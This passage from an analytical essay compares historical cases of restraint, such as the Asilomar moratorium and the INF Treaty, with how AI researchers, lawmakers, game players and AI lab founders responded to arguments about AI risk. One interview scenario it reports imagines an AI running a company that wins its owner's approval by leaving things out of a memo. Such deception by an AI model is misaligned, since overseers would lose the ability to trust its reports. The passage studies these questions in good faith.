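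In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into rules. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but private companies could choose whether to follow them. From the late 1970s the NIH relaxed the rules as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

Critics have long argued that the scientists were mainly protecting their own freedom. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they had made public policy in private. The agenda at Asilomar was narrow. *A Controversy On Tape* lists three questions raised by the new technique: whether altered organisms could endanger public health, whether it was ethical to move genes between species, and whether the work would lead to the genetic engineering of people. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that the press was already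 widely discussing the last of these, and that many scientists disliked the term "genetic engineering" because it made their work sound sinister. The organisers concentrated on the first question, which biologists could address with better laboratories, and left aside human genetic engineering and biological weapons.

The criticism is fair, but the biologists were still being cautious when they suspended some of their own experiments before anyone required it, even if they also wanted to avoid outside regulation. The halt was fairly easy for them, because most of their research could continue. Competitors were supposed to stop too, so a laboratory that waited could expect not to lose a discovery to one that didn't. Hardly any industry existed to object, and Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique during the halt. Microbiologists had also been handling dangerous germs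 for decades, so the biochemists who did much of the new work could borrow their methods. This gave them a good idea of how the halt would end, which made it easier to accept.

### Did a film change Ronald Reagan's mind?

Unlike the biologists, who could stop their own experiments, the physicists needed a president to listen. Ronald Reagan is the best-known example of a president who may have listened. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", but in December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished an entire class of missiles.

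Several things frightened Reagan in the autumn of 1983. On 10 October he watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war devastates Kansas and survivors die of radiation sickness. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Soon afterwards the defence secretary and the country's top general briefed him on the real plan for nuclear war, which he called "a most sobering experience". In early November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise, Able Archer 83. Some Soviet forces went on alert, and over the following months a British agent inside Soviet intelligence reported that Moscow had feared a real attack.

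In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argues that this experience changed American policy. In January 1984, Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the two countries' shared interest in avoiding war. Gorbachev didn't take power until March 1985, so he can't have been the reason for the speech.

However, Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years. He said on the radio in April 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. He had already invited the Soviet ambassador to the White House for a private talk in February 1983. He also had political reasons to sound peaceful in January 1984, with an election that November and a large movement demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons. And he believed his military build-up had put America in a strong enough position to negotiate.

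Reagan gave up little by making the speech. In November 1983, after the film and the briefing, he went ahead with deploying new American missiles in western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on those weapons. The two sides reached no major arms agreement until Gorbachev was in power and had made large concessions. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. Gorbachev also accepted inspections on Soviet soil and stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles include limits on Reagan's planned defence against nuclear attack.

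That defence plan shows how fear of a catastrophe can lead to different responses. Reagan hoped it would make nuclear missiles useless, but Soviet leaders thought it might let America strike first. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, which alarmed many of Reagan's allies. The talks collapsed because Reagan wouldn't limit testing of his defences to the laboratory.

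How close the world came to war over Able Archer is also disputed. A secret 1990 review for the American president concluded that the danger had been serious, while the historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders had not expected an attack. But Reagan's change of mind depended on what he believed about the danger.

The film and the briefing most likely strengthened a wish he already had and made him readier to accept a deal when Gorbachev offered one. They don't seem to have been enough on their own, since the rhetoric grew warmer but there was no treaty in the fourteen months between the speech and Gorbachev taking power.

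### Playing at nuclear war

One president's decisions can't show how leaders usually behave, and few leaders have had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The political scientist Reid Pauly therefore studied war games. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines records of Cold War exercises in which American officials and officers played governments in invented crises. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none, so fear of nuclear retaliation can't fully explain their reluctance. Pauly also considers other possible reasons, such as the weapons' limited military usefulness, the precedent their use would set, the effect on America's reputation, and the belief that using them was wrong.

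This is encouraging evidence about people who understood the danger, but every player in the games understood it, so there is no comparison group. The players also knew that no one would die and that no rival would really conquer them if they held back. Other games went badly. In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the strategist Paul Bracken describes a 1983 exercise called Proud Prophet, in which the defence secretary took part and the players followed existing American strategy. It ended in a nuclear war that killed half a billion people in the first exchanges.

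The games tested whether people would use weapons they already had. Governments can more easily refrain from using a weapon than from developing one, because a government that doesn't fire a missile still has it, while one that doesn't build any may face an enemy that has them. This may be why the Chicago scientists also concentrated on use.

### Four differences between the cases

| | Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | INF Treaty, 1987 |
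|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of restraint** | Possibly a longer war, and a huge investment with nothing to show for it | Some experiments delayed | A small part of each arsenal |
| **Who had to agree** | One government to stop the project, several to prevent an arms race | Many laboratories, mostly with public funding | Two governments |
| **Checking on others** | Very difficult in wartime | Informal, through colleagues and publications | Inspections on site |
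| **Reversing a halt** | Possible but slow | Easy | Possible, but new missiles take years |

Three cases that differ in so many ways can't show which difference mattered most, but how much each group would have to give up fits the pattern best. The biologists gave up a few months, and Reagan and Gorbachev gave up missiles they could do without, while stopping the Manhattan Project would have meant abandoning a weapon that might end a war.

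The number of people involved seems to matter less than whether anyone can put pressure on them. Hundreds of biologists jointly stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments, partly because they knew each other and later because a few funders paid for most of their work. In 1945 a single president could have halted the bomb but did not.

Checking on others helps only if they are willing to stop. Rabi and Fermi thought that a ban on hydrogen bomb tests would largely enforce itself, but Truman didn't trust the Soviet Union enough to try it. Franck and colleagues had expected this problem in 1945, when they wrote that only a lack of trust, and not a lack of desire for agreement, could prevent a deal. The same problem appears in the race models, where two sides that both fear disaster may still race. The biologists' voluntary moratorium had a similar weakness, though few of them could have known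 about it. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to use the new genetics in weapons, and the moratorium in the West did nothing to restrain it.

People agree more readily to a halt they can reverse, because they lose little if the danger turns out to be smaller than they thought. The biologists resumed their experiments within months, under rules that they later loosened. But a reversible halt is also easier to abandon. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty, accusing Russia of breaking it, and within weeks tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

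## What AI researchers, legislators and game players did after hearing the arguments

Most of the physicists and biologists had worked out the dangers of their research themselves. People who worry about the danger of AI have explained it to researchers and politicians, many of whom had hardly considered it, and have sometimes recorded how their listeners responded.

### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

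In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI system running a company. Its owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. But engineers struggle to specify such wishes precisely, so the system may pursue something slightly different. Gates then suggested that the system might notice its plans failing whenever people rejected them. If it needed their approval and they read only a one-page memo, it could win that approval by leaving things out. At some point in the conversation,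 55 of the researchers agreed that the first argument was valid, and 55 agreed that the second was.

At the end of July, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work.

Respondents could answer the question about actions only with yes or no, so their answers don't show what the 12 did. One might have given up something important by dropping a project that looked dangerous, while another might only have added a slide about safety to a lecture.

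The answers about beliefs are also hard to interpret, because Gates didn't ask which way people's beliefs had changed. Among researchers who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of those who accepted it may have believed it already, while some of the others may have found better reasons for rejecting it.

There was also no comparison group of similar researchers who had talked to Gates about something else. Some people would have changed their minds over those five months anyway, as they read new papers and talked to colleagues. A researcher who started reading about AI safety in June might credit the interview when it was a friend who had prompted the decision. The researchers were also replying to Gates, who had interviewed them, and may have wanted to be polite. The reply rate was high, so the results can't come only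 from the most enthusiastic interviewees, but people who agree to talk for an hour about the future of AI may be unusually curious.

The interviews also provide a small test of the intention-behaviour gap. Gates discussed with 55 of the researchers whether they would work on AI alignment, and 13 were interested. Eleven of the 13 answered the later question about new actions, and none of them had taken any. The 12 people who had done something had all turned the idea down or hadn't given an answer. This could be a coincidence, because if chance alone had decided which 12 of the 82 acted, there would still have been about a 15% probability that none of those 11 was among them. But it is a good reason not to count expressions of interest as results.

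Almost all the interested researchers had wanted to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive, before working on the topic. Perhaps nobody gave them a question or an incentive. Many of the 97 also assumed that governments, leading companies or society in general would keep AI under control. This resembles organisational licensing, except that the researchers were relying on safeguards that might not exist yet.

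### Do people worry because they know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. For example, Field asked them about scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Of the experts who knew the idea fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

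Field suggests that many sceptics haven't come across the research. If so, teaching them about it should make them more concerned. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, which could produce the same pattern. Field recruited most of the survey's safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety at Cambridge. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, but they knew the terminology well and strongly rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, rating it 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.27 among academics. In a small sample, a few people like this can create a correlation between familiarity and concern even if reading about AI safety didn't change any academic's views.

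Persuasion and selection can also combine. A student with a vague worry about AI might look for something to read, find it convincing, and apply for a fellowship where people discuss scalable oversight.

Field's survey also included an experiment that avoids the selection problem. Software randomly assigned each person one of four short readings: computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, or a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention extinction. People rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and the four readings had similar effects.

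This is evidence against quick persuasion, but we can't learn much from it about slow persuasion. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The readings also took less than five minutes, while a safety researcher may have spent years on the subject.

The survey also shows that agreeing with a statement of concern can mean little. Of the experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These figures may also exaggerate concern among AI experts in general, because only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

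A much larger survey found little sign that extinction is on researchers' minds. A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and let them answer in their own words. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, analysed 3,718 answers:

| Concern | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
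| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Karanam concludes that most researchers are preoccupied with how people use AI today. That seems right, but asking people about their greatest worry doesn't reveal their lesser ones. A researcher might see a one in ten chance of catastrophe within thirty years and still write about fake news, which is already happening. Field cites an AI Impacts survey in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%.

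More than half of Gates's interviewees accepted an argument about catastrophic risk after someone took time to explain it, whereas few people in the London survey raised the subject themselves. The comparison is rough because the two studies questioned different people several years apart, but it suggests that many researchers could agree with the argument in conversation and still rarely think about it at work.

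### Briefings for lawmakers

ControlAI's campaign provides evidence of what people with more formal power were prepared to do in public. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes giving 140 introductory briefings in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026. A parliamentarian took part in 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff only.

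ControlAI asked the lawmakers to support a statement that repeats experts' warnings about extinction, describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Some staff and members of Parliament (MPs) who were shown the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who didn't already support the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign.

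These figures come from the campaign and its allies. As lgonza acknowledges, the group behind the assessment works with ControlAI, which was given a chance to comment on a draft. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting may also be more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation.

It is also unclear how much the argument persuaded them. García Martínez recalls that the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and each further signature took less work. Some later signatories may have been following people they trusted, much as students pledged to avoid meat after hearing a classmate announce the same pledge. ControlAI could test this by choosing at random which lawmakers to invite first, as Hjort and colleagues did with Brazilian mayors, and then comparing what invited and uninvited lawmakers do in Parliament.

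One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what they could do about the problem, saying they could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier in the conversation. The experiments on fear appeals support this change, because warnings worked better when people believed they could do something useful.

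Some lawmakers have done more than sign. Besides the two debates in the House of Lords, a group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill in March 2026 that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it.

In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligent AI, restrict work that could lead to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. But it is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Downing Street to support the bill,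 but the government didn't think it was the right approach.

The campaign has also spread to other countries. By March 2026, ControlAI (2026) had briefed a total of 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. Canadian MPs and senators from several parties have called for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. US Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a government department to police the industry, according to Barrett's (2026) *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

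ControlAI clearly contributed to the British bill, since it wrote the text. The American bill came in the same year, but that alone doesn't show that ControlAI's briefings led to it. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) links the bills in both countries to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. García Martínez thinks that rapid progress in AI and the spread of sexualised deepfakes have also made British lawmakers more interested. Some of them might therefore have acted without a briefing.

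Most of the lawmakers who responded were not running the government. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, but only about one between a minister and ControlAI. Ministers may have rejected the bill because they hadn't heard the case for it, had heard it and disagreed, or didn't want to drive away investment. Their refusal is therefore weak evidence of whether understanding the argument would make them more cautious.

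Signatures can lead to a law, but usually alongside other pressure. lgonza compares ControlAI with the Big Ask, a climate campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005. It got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But around 200,000 people had also written to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations had joined the campaign. An MP who knew nothing about climate science could still have seen that many voters cared about climate change. ControlAI's British supporters had sent just over 10,000 emails by the time of lgonza's assessment.

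### A game about racing to build AI

Companies rarely decide whether to release an AI system that might escape human control, and they do so in private, so some researchers study these decisions through games. In one game, Intelligence Rising, usually 8 to 12 people form four teams. Two teams play governments, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent.

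Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or hacking a rival, and decides how much research to put into making AI more capable and how much into making it safe. Teams commit to their moves before they see anyone else's, and they can keep some secret. A facilitator then works out the consequences, sometimes by rolling dice. Research gradually unlocks more powerful technologies, ending with AI that could transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys such AI, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. Each team can win in its own way, but some outcomes are a loss for everyone.

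Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In 25 of these games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team accepted.

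Players in the role of companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, but left their own safety research until the end or tried to get someone else to pay for it. When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing, as *Racing to the Precipice* predicts for teams that can see how close their rivals are.

Players also cooperated at times. In nearly every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Players sometimes paused development before reaching the most advanced AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often prevented a catastrophe. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to build the technology together. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would keep its promise, and usually at least one chose to cheat.

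However, role-play is a poor guide to what the players would do in real life. Someone playing the head of Microsoft may race because they think the real head would. A player who would resign from an AI company over safety, as some real employees have, might still order the release in a game. Players also have nothing to fear from an imaginary catastrophe, and may find it more exciting than a pause.

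The structure of the game could also encourage racing. Suppose a team can deploy its AI on the last turn or wait for another year of testing. A real company that waited could release the system a year later, but the game would be over by then, so the team would never benefit from waiting. The designers also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, although they later found the pace surprisingly accurate.

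The evidence comes from the three people who designed and ran the game and helped write the paper. Their judgement affected what happened in each game, and they had completed the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. They are more reliable about whether any team accepted the offer to wait, which would have been memorable, than about how often teams did other things.

Players in Cold War exercises were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, so players don't always choose the most reckless option. But that caution may not extend to deploying advanced AI, which can look like winning rather than an obvious attack. The AI games had no comparison group of players who didn't know about the danger, so they can't show whether knowing about it made a difference. A better test would run the game with similar groups and explain the risk to only half of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw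 players change their beliefs about AI during the games, but concluded that giving companies and governments information isn't enough without changing their incentives.

### How much each response cost

The responses are easier to compare in order of how much people had to give up:

| Response | How many people | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing or co-sponsoring legislation | About a dozen British MPs | Time and some political influence |
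| Taking a new action at work | 12 of 82 AI researchers | Unknown, but possibly very little |
| Signing ControlAI's statement | 125 British lawmakers | Some risk to their reputation, mostly for the first to sign |
| Reporting a lasting effect on beliefs | 42 of 82 AI researchers | None |
| Delaying deployment in a game | No team in 43 games | None outside the game |

Among both the researchers and the lawmakers, fewer people chose the response that probably required more of them. About half of the researchers reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only about one in seven reported doing anything new. Many more lawmakers signed the statement than proposed legislation. The gap among lawmakers may also exist because a bill needs only one MP to introduce it, but the pattern is what we would expect if understanding changes what people say more often than what they do.

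The new action at work is the hardest to interpret. If one of the 12 researchers abandoned a promising project, that person may have given up more than any of the MPs did. A follow-up on what people stopped doing, and what they lost by stopping, would be far more useful than another survey of opinions.

The game is an exception because none of the players delayed, even though they would have lost nothing in real life by doing so. They could, however, have lost the victory they had spent hours pursuing. Lawmakers are in a different position because other people would bear most of the losses from a ban on superintelligence. An MP who votes for a ban may annoy the government and lose some friends in the technology industry, but doesn't have to close a company. Legislators may therefore be more willing than AI executives to act on the same argument.

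## Why people who feared advanced AI founded companies to build it

Some AI executives accepted the argument that advanced AI might be catastrophic before they had a company to lose. DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021), xAI (2023) and Safe Superintelligence (2024) all had founders who held this view and could easily have earned a living in other ways. Each set out to work at the frontier, training the most capable general AI models of its time.

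OpenAI is the best documented of the five, because Musk sued it in 2024 and the case made many of its founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gathers them in one place. The emails are better evidence of what the founders thought than later interviews, since the founders weren't writing with a lawsuit in mind in 2015. But lawyers chose which emails to use, and OpenAI published others to defend itself, so conversations that suited neither side may be missing.

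### DeepMind and its first investor

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. Legg had worried about AGI for years. In a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought it might wipe people out within about a year of reaching human level, and put the chance at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He wanted more people to know about the danger, but feared that large companies and governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

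DeepMind got its first major investment with the help of someone who feared AI at least as much as its founders did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who did much to develop the argument for catastrophic AI risk, hosted an annual AI conference funded by the investor Peter Thiel. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. Business Insider reports that Hassabis had prepared for a year and began by talking about chess because he knew Thiel loved it. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million. Hassabis later told Stanford University's president what plan he had pitched to investors: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026).

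The conference may have mattered only as a place to meet, since a founder willing to spend a year preparing for one conversation with Thiel would probably have found another way to have it. Still, people who wanted to warn the world about AI had brought the two together, and Thiel then funded the founder's effort to build it.

Legg didn't think working on safety alone would get far. In the 2011 interview he described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which nobody can make a machine safe without knowing roughly how it will work. Shortly before founding DeepMind, he had suggested creating a parent organisation that would fund several competing teams, develop general ideas about safety in the background, and concentrate on safety once a team made serious progress. Both plans left most of the safety work until the technology was close.

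Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, believes Hassabis planned to reach AGI first, with Google's resources behind him, and then use the lead to improve safety, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after these events, so his account is second-hand. The plan is sensible according to *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team far ahead of its rivals can be careful and still win, but it fails if a serious rival appears.

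### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and a serious rival, OpenAI, appeared the following year. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

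This is the replacement argument, and it depends entirely on the claim that nobody could stop AI. Altman gave no reasons for that claim in the email, and Musk didn't ask for any in his reply. They did consider calling for regulation, which might have slowed everyone down. But in June, Altman wrote that they should wait to release a letter on the subject until their own laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed.

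The argument also works only if the rival is less careful. The physicists at Los Alamos had feared a Nazi bomb, whereas DeepMind had been hiring people to work on AGI safety since about 2013. But Musk distrusted the people in charge. He testified in 2026 that OpenAI wouldn't exist if Google co-founder Larry Page hadn't called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about a potentially conscious AI (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

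The founders planned some safeguards. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The Verge describes another exhibit in which the founders discussed a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and Musk replied that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

Three weeks after OpenAI launched, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that OpenAI's promise to share its research might "increase the risk to the world". Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Within an hour Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, had summarised the worry accurately. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and AI improves very fast past a certain level, then sharing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of computers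 to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AGI approached, but that sharing was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

Few records show so clearly how someone understood a risk argument and decided what to do about it. Sutskever stated the argument correctly and took it seriously, but he changed only the plan for later years. That may have been reasonable, since the AI of 2016 was weak and publishing it probably endangered nobody, but it also meant that OpenAI gave up nothing at the time.

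Competition with DeepMind drove up OpenAI's salaries from the start. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's new staff large counteroffers, he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Greg Brockman, another founder, later reported that they had raised each salary by $100,000 the day after the launch. Musk told him to offer new recruits even more, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

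### Four founders who stopped trusting each other

By 2017 Sutskever had concluded that progress depended mostly on the size of experiments, and that OpenAI needed far more computing power than donations were likely to buy. The founders began planning a company that could take investment, and then had to decide who would control it. Musk wanted more than half the shares and "initial control", though he said his control would change quickly.

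On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and told him that his terms would let him become a dictator if he chose to. They asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also admitted letting the prospect of making money in two or three years drive their own decisions. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough, and soon stopped funding OpenAI's plans for growth.

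These four people shared a fear and had worked together for almost two years, yet they couldn't agree on which of them was safe to put in charge. Their disagreement is a problem for any strategy that depends on the right people controlling AI.

In January 2018 Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied with a plan for expansion that included more work on safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race. No other email from the founders comes as close to accepting that OpenAI might have to lose. In the same message Brockman called for a massive data centre, custom hardware and more than twenty times as many staff as OpenAI had at the start of 2017.

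Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, told Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse by helping Google for free. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and Musk agreed, though the same concern could have been a reason to close OpenAI or turn it into a safety institute. OpenAI's other leaders refused, and Musk left the board in February. That December he put the chance of OpenAI being relevant at 0% and wrote, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis", according to exhibits indexed by Tech Emails.

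OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. It has since said that it had to change its structure to raise the capital it needed, and Altman defended the change in court on similar grounds. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity. The trial in spring 2026 didn't settle whether they had betrayed OpenAI's mission. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted that finding without ruling on the merits.

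### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. No emails like OpenAI's have become public, so the evidence for why they left comes from the founders' accounts. Dario has said he found it more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to argue against someone else's.

His earlier statements suggest why he didn't leave the field altogether. In remarks at a 2017 conference, quoted by AI Impacts, he said he was very concerned that bad things could happen because of alignment problems or the wrong people controlling AI. But he was also worried that civilisation might not survive another 100 or 200 years without AI. "I think it's terrifying in all directions," he said, "but not building AI isn't an option".

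Musk's second AI company is harder to reconcile with his warnings. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Kahn (2023) named him among the first signatories, along with Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Musk incorporated xAI at about the same time, a point OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt raised when cross-examining him (Robertson, 2026).

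Someone can consistently believe that everyone should stop building advanced AI and still keep building it while others do. Musk took roughly this position when he introduced xAI in July 2023, saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could but that this wasn't realistic. However, he would have given up very little under the six-month pause he had signed a letter supporting. xAI had no model close to GPT-4, so a pause on training anything more powerful would have held back its rivals while it caught up. We therefore can't tell from Musk's signature whether he was willing to give anything up.

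Musk argued in court that the people building AGI should not have to make money, then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. Savitt, a lawyer for Musk's opponents, implied that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in charge. A lawyer in that position would be expected to argue this, but the emails from 2017 give it some support. Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer tried to introduce expert testimony on human extinction, the judge called it "ironic" that Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space".

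Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, six months after voting as a director to remove Altman, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In its launch statement, the company promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure couldn't distort its work. It also promised to advance its AI as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

The pattern is easier to see with the five companies side by side:

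| Company | Whom the founders distrusted | What they planned to do differently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Nobody in particular | Get far enough ahead to have time for safety |
| OpenAI | Google and DeepMind | Use a nonprofit to spread the benefits widely |
| Anthropic | OpenAI's leaders | Study safety on models as capable as anyone's |
| xAI | OpenAI and Google | Build an AI that seeks the truth |
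| Safe Superintelligence | Companies with products to sell | Release nothing until superintelligence is safe |

After DeepMind, each group of founders was reacting partly to companies started by people who had also feared advanced AI. Musk and Altman, who feared DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, co-founded OpenAI. The Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI to compete with Altman. Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence, had worked with both Musk and Altman at OpenAI.

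### The case for building it

The founders' reasoning is stronger than these quarrels make it look. If a technology will be built no matter what any one person does, it matters who leads its development. A company whose leaders worry about extinction may delay a dangerous release that another company would rush out. For this to work, a founder only has to be somewhat more careful than whoever would otherwise lead.

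Safety researchers also need advanced models to study. A method for catching a model that deceives its users can't be tested properly on a model too simple to deceive anyone. Anthropic has long used this argument to defend its work at the frontier, and Legg's chicken-and-egg problem was an early version of it. A company without leading models might have to rely on its competitors for access to the systems that matter most for this research.

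Leading companies can also make AI safety research more respectable. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that hiring anyone to work on AGI safety was very hard in DeepMind's early days. The first person the company recruited, in about 2013, had already published on the subject but would only work on it part-time because he feared damaging his career. Legg thinks that having a safety group at a successful company gave the field credibility. In 2018, Brockman similarly wanted OpenAI to give governments advice they could trust and to set an example that would keep other companies honest.

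Amodei goes further and argues that not building AI is also dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that other dangers such as engineered viruses have a 20% chance of destroying civilisation over the next century, and that AI would remove those dangers but has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. Building AI would then be safer than never building it. Someone who believed something like this could fully accept the argument that AI is risky and still want to build it.

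But they would not justify going ahead quickly. Waiting ten years would add only about 2 percentage points of risk from other causes, so it would be the better choice if researchers could use that time to cut the risk from AI from 10% to 5%. Amodei's argument is therefore good against a permanent ban on advanced AI but much weaker against slowing it down.

Another problem with the idea that a careful company should lead is that founders judge their own carefulness. They have a record of distrusting one another, which suggests that at least some of them overestimated how careful they were, since they can't all have been the safest.

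### Did the warnings start the race?

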